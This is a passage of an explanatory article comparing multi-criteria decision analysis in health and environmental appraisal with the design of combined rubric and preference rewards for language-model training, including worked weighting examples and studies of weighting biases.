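# Combining Several Values into One AI Reward: Lessons from Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in Health and Environmental Appraisal

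## How appraisal and AI training turn several values into one number

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options that differ in several ways, such as drugs with different effectiveness, side effects and convenience. An analyst scores each option on each criterion, or quality that matters to the decision, and usually combines the scores into one total. The methods grew out of operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. Governments and companies use them for decisions on transport, energy, defence and the environment. Health agencies adopted them relatively late and now use them to help decide which treatments to pay for.

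Developers of AI language models also have to combine several scores into one. They want a model's answers to be accurate, safe, helpful and readable, but the usual training methods require a single number for each answer. Mathematicians call any rule that combines scores in this way a scalarization. AI developers often use the same rule that dominates health appraisal, which is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Planners and health economists have had decades to find out how that rule goes wrong, compared with a few years for AI developers.

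### The steps of an appraisal

*Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making* (Thokala, Devlin and colleagues, 2016), a task-force report for the international health economics society ISPOR, divides the analysis into eight steps. In the early steps, the people in charge agree what the decision is and who has a say in it, choose the criteria, and collect evidence on how each option performs, such as how many months patients survive on each drug. They put the evidence in a table of options against criteria. Some appraisals stop there, and a committee uses the table to debate the decision. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, piloted a table of this kind to compare a medicine's benefits with its risks.

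Most appraisals go on to scoring. Analysts can't add months of survival to numbers of side effects, so they convert each measurement to a common scale, usually from 0 to 100, which is called normalisation. A score also expresses a preference, because ten points should be worth the same anywhere on the scale. In Thokala and colleagues' worked example, a rise from 0.15 to 0.23 units on one criterion earns ten points, while an equal rise from 0.55 to 0.63 earns five, because the imagined decision makers care more about improvement where performance is poor.

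The next step is to set weights, which work like exchange rates. Points on different criteria all represent value, as euros and dollars do, but adding them requires a rate. A common way to find the rates is swing weighting, which means asking people how much they value a move, or swing, from the worst to the best level on each criterion. The most valued swing gets 100 points and the others get points in proportion. In the ISPOR example, three criteria receive 60, 100 and 80 points, and dividing each by the total of 240 gives weights of 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33.

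Deciding whose answers should count is as much a political question as a technical one. In *Design of a multiple criteria decision analysis framework*, Sánchez-Martínez, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2024) asked 35 health professionals and 494 residents to divide 100 points among groups of criteria for the regional health service of Murcia, Spain. They then gave the professionals as a group the same weight as the residents, because the residents would have far outweighed them if all the answers had been pooled.

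With scores and weights in hand, the total for an option *a* is

V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

where s₁ to sₙ are the option's scores on the n criteria and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which add up to 1. Analysts call this the weighted sum, or the additive model. In the ISPOR example it gives 58.25 to one option and 55.55 to the other.

Before reporting that result, a careful analyst does a final sensitivity check, changing uncertain inputs to see whether the order holds. In this example, the order changes if a second source puts the losing option's performance on one criterion at 6 units instead of 6.5 (lower is better), because its total then rises to 59.75 and it wins. Changing the weights can also reverse the order. In the British government's guide for its own analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), four criteria start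 with weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, and the best option leads by 85 to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, the runner-up leads by 83 to 82.5. Both examples were invented for teaching, and they show why a small lead may not be reliable.

### A health budget and a nuclear waste programme

Thailand used MCDA in 2009 and 2010 to help decide what its universal health scheme should cover. As Thokala and colleagues recount, a panel collected 17 proposed treatments and programmes, and the project team assessed them on five criteria: the number of people affected, effectiveness, variation in medical practice, the economic effect on households, and equity. After discussion, nine went forward. Researchers worked out their value for money and budget impact, and decision makers deliberated over which to adopt. MCDA therefore filtered the proposals before ordinary economic appraisal.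 Lombardy, in Italy, uses it nearer the end of the process. Since 2011 the region has scored health technologies on 15 criteria and considered six qualitative judgements alongside the score. The review *Multi Criteria Decision Analysis in Health Technology Assessment*, based on a literature search in January 2026, found MCDA frameworks for drug reimbursement in at least 20 countries and regions, from Norway to Ghana.

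Environmental planners have also produced many cases. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) analysed 61 environmental and energy appraisals in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* The British search for somewhere to put radioactive waste has an unusually full public record. The government's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) began with 15 methods, including burial in ice sheets and launch into space. Its report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), describes what it did next. The committee first struck out methods that broke international treaties, lacked any proof of concept or put an unacceptable burden on future generations. It then divided the remaining methods into 14 variants of storage and disposal. Specialists scored these against 11 headline criteria, which were split into 27 narrower ones. The committee set the weights itself,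 in public, after hearing from citizens' panels, interest groups and schools.

The weights were far from equal. According to CoRWM's *Why Geological Disposal?* (2018), public safety over the first 300 years received 23.3 per cent and socio-economic effects 0.9 per cent. Cost received no weight because the estimates were so uncertain that the committee preferred to test their effect separately. Geological disposal, deep in rock, ranked above storage, mainly because the specialists scored it higher on early public safety and on the burden left to future generations. The committee then varied the weights. In the harshest test, which gave much more weight to the environment, amenity, flexibility and ease of implementation, geological disposal still came first, though underground stores near the existing sites were very close behind.

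Although the ranking was stable, the committee did not choose an option by its total alone. Its members wrote that MCDA "cannot make the choice between options", and they compared the result with a separate assessment of each option as a whole. Most users of MCDA in health treat their totals the same way. New Zealand's points system for elective surgery is an exception. Clinicians score each patient on fixed criteria, and the total determines the patient's rank for treatment. A reward in AI training is more like this points system than like the committee's use of MCDA.

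### Rewards, judges and rubrics

A language model writes by drawing one word or fragment of a word after another at random, with probabilities that come from its training. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers. In reinforcement learning, developers sample several answers to a prompt, give each a number called the reward, and adjust the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely and answers with low rewards less likely. They repeat this over thousands of prompts.

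Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual aim as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, and E an average over prompts and sampled answers. The second term measures how far the answer probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, usually the one that training started from. β is the weight on that term. The reward r has to reflect everything the developers want except staying close to the reference model.

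For mathematics and programming, r is easy to find because a program can compare the answer with the known solution, or run the code and see whether it passes its tests. Advice to a patient has no known solution to check against. Developers can train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, but such models tend to rely on surface features such as length. Developers can also use a judge, a second language model that scores the first one's answers against stated criteria. A rubric reward is a reward based on a judge's verdicts on a checklist.

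The version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested is a weighted sum with one extra step:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Each cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets checklist item j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that item. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes rewards comparable between prompts whose checklists differ in length.

For about 20,000 medical prompts, Gunjal and colleagues had a strong language model write a checklist of 7 to 20 items per prompt, guided by a reference answer. The model labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the team set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. A pitfall item describes avoiding an error, so an answer earns credit for meeting it. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The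 GRPO algorithm updated the small model based on how each answer's reward compared with those of the other answers to the same prompt.

Under these weights, an "essential" item counts somewhat more than the others but is not required. Take a checklist with one item of each kind, so that the weights add up to 2.9. An answer that misses only the optional item gets 2.6/2.9, or 0.90, while one that misses only the essential item gets 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. On a longer checklist with several essential items, missing one of them lowers the reward even less.

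Gunjal and colleagues also tried a method without an explicit sum, in which the judge reads the whole checklist with its labels and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This method did better overall than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking schemes by physicians, it improved on a judge that rated answers without a checklist by up to 31 per cent in relative terms. The team found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but sometimes brittle and hard to tune. Using a single overall rating still involves trading criteria off against each other, but this happens inside the judge model, where nobody can read off the weights.

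Other developers vary the weights with the question. In *Pragma-VL* (2026), a method for models that handle images as well as text, the reward model produces separate scores for helpfulness and safety, along with a total weighted according to what the user asked. Training uses the total, while the separate scores help people interpret the result.

### Two answers about chest pain

Suppose a patient tells a medical chatbot that he has had a tight pain in his chest for an hour and that it has spread to his left arm. The model produces two answers. Answer A tells him to call an ambulance now and adds a few loosely worded sentences about heart attacks. Answer B gives a long, mostly correct account of the causes of chest pain, the tests doctors use and how treatment works, and near the end suggests seeing a doctor this week. A judge scores both answers from 0 to 100 on urgency (whether the answer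 sends the patient to emergency care at once), accuracy and completeness.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.3 | 90 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 70 | 80 |
| Completeness | 0.4 | 40 | 100 |
| Weighted total | | 64 | 70 |

Answer A scores 27 + 21 + 16 = 64 points and answer B scores 6 + 24 + 40 = 70. A patient who followed B's advice could die at home, but B wins because its completeness makes up for its failure on urgency. Appraisers call this compensation, and it happens wherever people add scores. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Langhans and Lienert, 2016) gives the example of a river whose fish are in a very bad state but whose bottom-dwelling organisms are in a very good one, which brings its biodiversity score back to the middle.

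A quick sensitivity check is to move 0.05 of weight from completeness to urgency. The three weights become 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, and A leads by 66.5 to 66. A committee that saw this would stop and argue about the weights, and someone would probably point out that the patient needs an ambulance whatever the weights are. In a training run with the original weights, nobody looks at this pair of answers, and the update makes answers like B more likely. If the same scoring covers thousands of medical prompts, the model drifts towards thorough essays.

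Developers can also use the scores as a gate, which is a pass-or-fail rule. A gate may apply to a single answer, as when software blocks a reply before the user sees it. It may apply to a reward, which drops to zero if the answer fails on urgency, or to a whole system, which the company does not release until it passes a set of emergency cases. Appraisers also use gates. The waste committee struck out methods that broke treaties, and before British officials start scoring, they drop any choice that rates red on a critical factor.

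The difference from a training reward lies in which distinctions matter. Under a reward, every point counts: B's lead of six points pushes the model one way, and a lead of twelve would push harder. At a gate only the side of the line matters, and an answer that clears it by one point does as well as an answer that clears it by forty. A gate on finished answers also leaves the model as it was, so the model will go on producing what the gate blocks, whereas a reward changes what the model tends to write. But a gate is only as good as the quantity it tests. A pass mark of 65 on the weighted total would let B through and stop A. A minimum of 50 on urgency alone would do the reverse. (A veto, which some methods of comparing options in pairs include, depends instead on how far an option falls behind its rival.)

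The table leaves several questions open. What does a weight of 0.3 on urgency mean, and would it mean the same if the worst answer on the scale were merely slow to recommend an ambulance? Could doctors, patients or developers supply such weights reliably? Would A and B keep their order if the model had also written a third answer? How often in practice does a total like 70 include a score as low as 20 that the total doesn't show, and how much harm does that do? If adding is the wrong rule, appraisers have alternatives, including products, minimums, pairwise comparisons and fixed floors. But they developed most of these for choosing from a list of drugs or sites, which don't change in response to their scores, whereas a model in training does.

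## What a weight means and why it depends on the scale

The weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates between criteria, so their ratios are what matter. The weight of 0.3 on urgency in the chest-pain example therefore doesn't show by itself how important urgency is. Completeness has a weight of 0.4, so three points of completeness offset four points of urgency. Answer B leads by 60 points on completeness, which offsets 80 points of urgency, and by 10 on accuracy, which offsets another 10. Answer A leads by only 70 points on urgency, so B wins.

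Someone who says that urgency is very important has not yet given a rate for trading it against other criteria. A criterion's weight should reflect both how important it is and how much the options differ on it. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual from 2009, gives the example of a car buyer who thinks price very important in general. Price should get a low weight if the five cars on the shortlist differ by only £200, and probably a higher one if they differ by £2,000. Safety can likewise rightly receive a lower weight than maintenance costs when all the options are about equally safe. In another of the manual's examples, a family is choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but every toaster on the shortlist has one of the top two ratings for it, so the family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and gives 30 to a price difference of £12.

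A weight applies to a particular range, from the worst to the best level on the scale. *The use of MCDA in HTA* (Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues, 2018), on health technology assessment (the evaluation of treatments for public funding), gives an example with two criteria. The share of patients who respond to a drug within a year runs from 10 to 90 per cent and has a weight of 0.5. The yearly risk of a serious side effect runs from 50 per cent down to 0 and has a weight of 0.25. The full improvement in response is therefore worth twice the full reduction in risk. But the scales differ in length, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.8 percentage points of response. If the risk scale ran only from 10 per cent to 0 and kept its weight of 0.25, the same one-point cut would be worth four points of response.

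### When scores can be added

One condition for these exchange rates to work is that equal gaps between scores stand for equal strengths of preference. The toaster family, for example, agrees that paying £25 instead of £20 is as bad as paying £30 instead of £25, and gives each step 42 points. A judge model that returns numbers from 0 to 100 may do little more than rank answers. If the judge had given A 95 and B 0 for urgency, instead of 90 and 20, their order on urgency would be the same, but A would win overall by 65.5 to 64.

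The criteria also must not count the same thing twice. According to Marsh and colleagues, over 40 per cent of the MCDAs meant to support coverage or reimbursement decisions included cost-effectiveness alongside other criteria for cost and effectiveness. Some overlaps are harder to fix. If an appraisal scores both a drug's efficacy and patient-reported improvement, the weight on patients' reports should cover only what they add to efficacy, and few people could judge that. Marsh and colleagues recommend redefining or removing a criterion, or running the analysis more than once with only one of the overlapping criteria each time. Long checklists for AI answers can also double-count. If one item asks whether the answer recommends emergency care, another whether it conveys the seriousness of the symptoms and another whether it avoids telling the patient to wait, a single failure can lower the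 score three times.

Marsh and colleagues are more concerned about preferential independence, the condition that the worth of a gain on some criteria does not depend on the levels of the others. This is different from statistical independence. Cars with better interiors usually cost more, the manual points out, but people can say which interior they prefer without knowing the price. With wine, most people's preference depends on the main dish. An assessor who can't score one criterion without checking another has found a dependence of this kind. A judge model returns a score whether or not such a dependence exists, so its scoring doesn't reveal one.

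Health appraisals often break this condition. Research suggests that how much people value a given health gain depends on the severity of the disease, yet more than 40 per cent of the MCDAs for coverage or reimbursement added separate scores for health gain and severity. Marsh and colleagues examined a German application of EVIDEM, a well-known scoring framework for health technologies. It gave 0.086 for a major improvement in efficacy and 0.074 for entering a field where the existing treatment has major limitations. The model therefore gave almost the same score to a small improvement on a treatment that doesn't work as to a major improvement on one that already does, and even a placebo could score highly. The chest-pain example has the same flaw. A full account of heart tests is useful to a patient who has already called an ambulance and close to worthless to one who plans to wait at home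 until later in the week, but the weighted sum gives it 40 points in both cases.

Analysts can restructure the criteria or use a formula that multiplies some of the scores. According to the manual, simple addition is adequate for most government work if the bottom of each scale is the minimum acceptable level and officials reject anything below it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a training reward that has no such minimum.

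### Stretching one scale

Even when scores meet all these conditions, the weights are only right for the scales on which people set them. Suppose a developer rescales urgency in the chest-pain example so that the worse answer gets 0 and the better one gets 100, a common form of normalisation. The answers haven't changed, and the developer keeps the same weights.

| Urgency scale | Urgency weight | Total for A | Total for B |
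|---|---|---|---|
| Original (A 90, B 20) | 0.3 | 64 | 70 |
| Stretched (A 100, B 0) | 0.3 | 67 | 64 |
| Stretched (A 100, B 0) | 0.21 | 58 | 64 |

A now wins by three points. The stretched scale spreads 70 of the old points over 100 new ones, so each new point represents only 0.7 of an old one, and the weight of 0.3 should be multiplied by 0.7 to give 0.21. This restores B's lead of six points. The weights now add up to 0.91, but dividing them all by 0.91 would not change the order. Here the mistake happens to produce the better answer, but on another prompt it could just as easily produce the worse one.

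In *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making*, Steele, Carmel and colleagues (2009) warned environmental planners that if analysts hold the weights constant, the ranking depends on the scoring scales they choose. According to a blog summary of the article, *Uses and Misuses of Multi-Criteria Decision Matrix (MCDA) in Environmental Decision-Making* (2012), Steele and colleagues wrote that "criteria weights, taken on their own, are meaningless". They advised analysts to consider scales and weights together from the start, instead of testing each separately. They especially criticized the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that compares items in pairs, because it obscures the link between scales and weights.

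Health appraisers make the same mistake. Marsh and colleagues write that half of the MCDAs that reported how they set weights used a method that ignored the ranges. In the German application, participants rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, so no weight could be more than five times another. They gave these ratings before learning any details of the technology, and the efficacy scale ran from "lower" to "major improvement" without figures. The type of medical service received a weight of 0.067 and safety 0.070. Taken literally, these weights imply that the participants would prefer a treatment that relieves symptoms and greatly improves safety to a cure with a worse safety record. Marsh and colleagues doubt that people want this, but they can't call it wrong, because nobody had specified how severe the disease was or how large the risks were.

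Swing weighting requires analysts to state the range of performance on each criterion. But analysts building a framework for all new drugs can't know these ranges in advance, because many of the drugs are still in development when people set the weights. Marsh and colleagues see two options: setting weights for the whole range of possible performance, or giving up on a generic framework.

Developers who write one reward formula for all medical prompts face a similar choice. Answers about chest pain may differ greatly in urgency, while answers about hay fever hardly differ. A fixed scale works for both if a given score describes the same behaviour on every prompt. If the developer instead stretches each prompt's scores to fill the scale, a trivial difference between two hay fever answers counts as much as the difference between telling someone to call an ambulance and telling them to wait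 until later in the week.

### Scores learned from preferences

A judge's scale at least has a written description. Reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers don't have one. Developers usually train them with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula first used to rate players from the results of their matches. The probability that raters prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ on prompt x is

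P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score that the reward model learns. If two answers have the same score, raters should split evenly between them. A gap of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 means that they choose it 95 per cent of the time.

The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt therefore leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. This is harmless when training compares answers to the same prompt, because the added amount cancels out. It matters when the score is used as a gate, because a pass mark of 4 could be strict on one prompt and lenient on another. *The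 Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that developers who want to use such scores for safety gating need an extra calibration step.

The size of the unit is a bigger problem for weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts with a general model in which the random noise in judgements can have any scale, then derives the Bradley-Terry model by setting that scale to 1, so the scores are measured in units of the noise. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a variant in which each rater has a reliability parameter that scales the difference between two scores.

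Suppose a developer trains one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. One answer is better than another on both, by amounts that people would value equally. Raters agree on the safer answer 95 per cent of the time but on the more helpful one only 73 per cent of the time, because helpfulness is more a matter of taste. The two answers then differ by about 3 in safety score and about 1 in helpfulness score. With equal weights, safety has three times as much influence on the total. If the developer hires more consistent raters for helpfulness, its influence grows even though the weights stay the same.

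The scale matters much less with a single reward model. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order for later optimisation. Any change to the scores that preserves this order would then be acceptable. Adding two rewards also requires the right gaps between scores, because the sizes of those gaps determine which criterion prevails.

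Equal gaps in a Bradley-Terry score don't represent equal improvements either. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats a reference answer 99 per cent of the time with one that beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. If the reference is already good, people would barely notice the difference. Yet the two scores differ by 2.3, as much as the scores of an answer that beats the reference 50 per cent of the time and one that beats it 91 per cent of the time. Training on the raw score, with a penalty weight of 1 for moving away from the starting model, multiplies the ratio of the slightly better answer's probability to the other's by ten.

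Their remedy replaces the raw score with the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats a reference:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal, such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled answers. The new score rises steadily below the reference and flattens out above it, so the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the relative probability by a factor of only 1.01. This gives each criterion a stated anchor, but the score still depends on how consistently raters choose. The choice of reference also acts partly as a weight, because a more demanding reference leaves more room for gains on that criterion.

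### Declared weights and actual influence

Designers of country rankings and university league tables have a related problem. They publish weights as statements of importance, and readers take them that way. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, tested whether the criteria in such rankings had the influence that the weights suggested. For each criterion they asked how much less the totals would vary, on average, if that criterion were held fixed. They called this share the main effect:

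Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here y is the total and xᵢ is the score on criterion i. When the relation between the two is linear, Sᵢ is the square of their correlation.

They give the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. If publication scores have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, and the three are unrelated, publications have a main effect of 0.778 and the others 0.016 each. Rescaling all three to the same variance fixes this case. But if the rescaled teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7, each has a main effect of 0.657, against 0.227 for publications. Staff who do well on teaching also tend to do well on administration, so these two criteria together dominate the ranking.

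Paruolo and colleagues found large discrepancies between weight and influence in several of the six real indices they examined. In the 2009 edition of the United Nations' Human Development Index, life expectancy had a weight of 33 per cent and enrolment in education 11 per cent. Their main effects were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.81, because countries that did well on one criterion usually did well on all of them. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement*'s university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 per cent but only 9 per cent of the influence, when the main effects are rescaled to add up to 1. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to the sustainable use of resources and to a category called "sustainable world". Holding the first constant would have removed about two-thirds of the variation in the totals, and holding the second constant less than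 a tenth. In this index, countries that did well in some categories tended to do badly in others.

Choosing other weights would not always have solved this. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would have produced the declared importance. In four of them, some weights had to be negative, which would penalise a country for doing well on those criteria. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights, and it required 0.41 for "sustainable world" and 0.16 for the use of resources. The 2010 Human Development Index, which multiplies three scores instead of adding them, came closest to its declared balance. Adding the scores would have given about the same balance, because the three criteria had similar variances and similar correlations with one another.

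A low main effect doesn't always mean that a weight is wrong. If every sampled answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, urgency should not affect which answer wins, and with a correct exchange rate it doesn't. The test can show that a claim about a criterion's importance is false, but it can't show whether the criterion has little influence because the options are truly alike or because the scale has compressed real differences.

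The same ambiguity affects a common correction in AI training. When developers add several rewards and GRPO then rescales the total, the rewards that vary most have the most influence, and those that vary little can have almost none. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each reward separately before adding them, as the dean could do with her three scores. This helps when one reward simply uses bigger numbers. But it also enlarges small differences that should have little influence, and it changes the exchange rate between rewards from prompt to prompt, depending on how much the sampled answers vary.

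### Unequal gains from an AI judge

Differences in an AI judge's confidence can give criteria unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that answer yes or no to each checklist item. Each item's score was the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". The reward gain for a criterion was the average score of answers that truly met it minus the average score of those that didn't. A criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by this gain.

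On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, the gains of a small open judge, Mistral-7B, had a mean of 21.95 and a variance of 86.2, which is a standard deviation of about 9.3. A criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the mean therefore counts about two and a half times as much as one with a gain one standard deviation below, even though their assigned weights are equal.

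Fan and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, but the rankings got worse, even with the correct labels, which developers normally don't have. The share of answer groups that the reward put in exactly the right order fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent. This happened because a judge's scores also contain errors, and dividing by a small gain magnifies those errors along with the real difference.

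Unequal gains can also widen the lead of the answer that meets more criteria, if it meets the ones with large gains. Otherwise they shrink its lead and may reverse the order. Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.00 per cent of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.44 per cent when it favoured the other.

Fan and colleagues therefore limited extreme scores without trying to equalise the gains. For each prompt, their method divides the scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and clips any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. Before weighting, no criterion can then contribute more than the distance between the medians. With Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, clipping raised the share of exact rankings from 75.30 to 77.22 per cent. A stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 84.89 per cent without clipping, so the quality of the judge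 mattered more than clipping. The effect of clipping was larger in training. On WritingBench, a writing test scored from 10 to 100, training on the raw scores improved a model from 43.32 to 45.83 on average over three runs, and training on the clipped scores improved it to 52.24.

The study also compared equal weights with the benchmark's official ones. The official weights produced fewer exact rankings than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. Fan and colleagues conclude that using stated importance directly as a weight is unreliable. However, they defined the correct order by the number of criteria each answer met, counting all criteria equally. Official weights that count some criteria more than others had little chance of doing well on that measure, so the result is weak evidence against them.

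### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, give up adding points altogether. They borrow from educational testing, where examiners use a pupil's answers to estimate an ability that they can't observe directly. Each checklist item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The probability that an answer of quality z passes item j is

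P(pass) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior assumption that quality follows a normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the item, and training updates it as the model's answers change.

Two answers that earn the same number of points can now receive different rewards. When all items had equal discrimination, the method separated 83.3 per cent of the pairs of answers that had passed the same number of items on a medical dataset, and 39.3 per cent on a science dataset. This separation depends on the shape of the curve. With the logistic curve, σ, the ranking would again follow a weighted sum, with the discriminations as weights. Unlike exchange rates, which express what meeting an item is worth, those weights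 would express how much a verdict reveals about the answer's overall quality.

Yazdani and colleagues trained one version of the small model Qwen3.5-4B with this reward and another with the usual weighted sum. The version trained with the new reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria, averaged over four datasets. Its advantage was 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder items in the medical and science datasets. The method also picks out the most informative items, and with half as many verdicts per answer it came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum using all the verdicts. The researchers trained each version only once, so the 1.7 points could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

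The method assumes that better answers are more likely to pass each item and that, among answers of equal quality, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. This is plausible for a science question whose items all test the same understanding, but less so when criteria conflict, as urgency and completeness do in the chest-pain example. If thorough answers tend to bury the advice to call an ambulance, no single quality explains the verdicts on both criteria. An answer like B, which passes nearly every item on accuracy and completeness, could then get a high quality estimate despite failing the one item the patient's life depends on.

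## Biases in how people set weights

The calculations so far take the weights as given. Since the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts have tested how well people set weights. They have found that a person's weights can change with the wording of the question, the length of the list of criteria or the first number mentioned.

### Five ways to ask

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, gave 336 people an imaginary choice between flats that differed in monthly rent (€600 to €1,500), distance to work (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). The same choice can illustrate the main ways of asking people for weights.

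In direct rating, the analyst asks how important rent and each of the other two criteria are, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. In point allocation, the person divides 100 points among the three, so more for rent means less for something else. Analysts who use either of these methods often don't mention how much the rents differ. In swing weighting, the person imagines a flat that is worst on all three criteria, gives 100 points to the first improvement she would make, and rates the other improvements relative to it. SMART, an older method, gives the least important criterion 10 points and the others more.

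In a trade-off question, people give their point of indifference between two options. Suppose one flat costs €1,500 and is 5 kilometres from work, and another is 15 kilometres from work. How low must the second rent be for the two flats to be equally attractive? If the answer is €1,200 and every euro counts the same, the whole improvement in the commute is worth €300, a third of the €900 range in rent, so distance should have a third of the weight of rent.

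In a discrete choice experiment, people make a series of choices, each between two complete flats, and a statistician works out which weights best explain those choices. This takes more participants and more complicated analysis than swing weighting, which gives each person's weights directly.

### Same patients, different weights

If the last three methods measure the same exchange rates, they should give similar results. Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, tested two of them on 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. Each patient made 12 choices between pairs of treatments and also did a swing weighting of the same five criteria. The average weights for the Italian patients were:

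| Improvement | Discrete choice | Swing weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival, from 10 to 40 per cent | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Risk of extreme tiredness, from 60 to 10 per cent | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Hair loss, from complete to none | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Risk of lasting skin problems, from 40 to 10 per cent | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Treatment by mouth instead of a 24-hour infusion | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The Belgian results were similar, with a weight for survival of 0.59 by discrete choice and 0.31 by swing weighting. In Italy, treatment by mouth came last by one method and third by the other. If each percentage point of survival counts the same, the discrete choice weights imply that avoiding the infusion is worth about 2 points of five-year survival, while the swing weights imply about 16.

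Veldwijk and colleagues prefer discrete choice. They suspect that the swing task made the weights too similar because patients could give points to one criterion without taking any from another. In a follow-up, 14 of the Italian patients divided a fixed 100 points, and their weights came closer to the discrete choice results. Still, nobody knows the true weights, and a patient who simplified the discrete choices by looking only at survival would have made survival seem more important than it was to her.

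Average weights can hide differences between methods and between people. In *Does technique matter* (Van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2014), 60 Dutch and Canadian students weighted the 14 criteria of the EVIDEM framework. Every student rated the criteria from 1 to 5 and also used a second method, such as comparing them in pairs or picking the most and least important from sets of four. The average weights from every method, applied to scores from an earlier appraisal, gave a total between 45 and 47 per cent of the maximum. But each student's two sets of weights agreed only moderately, with average correlations between 0.43 and 0.66. When students compared criteria in pairs, their individual totals ranged from 38 to 59 per cent.

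Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over many people drift towards equal weights. If one person weights two criteria 0.8 and 0.2 and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, which neither believes. Van Til and colleagues conclude that the weighting method hardly matters for group decisions, but averages from different methods may agree partly because averaging has removed the disagreements.

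Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, attributes much of the variation in weights between methods to the numbers people like to use. In her internet experiment with Hämäläinen, participants tended to move away from the starting number in nearly even steps. In her example, someone gives four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 points when starting from the least important, but 70, 80, 90 and 100 when starting from the most important. The ranking is the same, but the top criterion's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Pöyhönen concludes that people's numbers mostly express a ranking, while the theory treats them as exact ratios.

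Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve this problem. In the same experiment, some participants compared criteria using phrases that the researchers converted to numbers. On one scale "strongly more important" meant 5 times as important, and on the other it meant 2.33 times. Participants used the phrase about equally often on both scales, in 22 and 18 per cent of comparisons, so the resulting weights depended heavily on the researchers' conversion. Developers make the same kind of conversion when they label checklist items "essential" or "important" and then pick a number for each label.

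### Ignored ranges and stand-in measures

In an example from Marttunen and colleagues, a new option widens the gap between the lowest and highest cost from €100,000 to €500,000. If cost had a weight of 0.20 and each euro still matters as much, the weight should rise to 0.56. In the experiments they reviewed, people raised such weights too little, a bias called range insensitivity.

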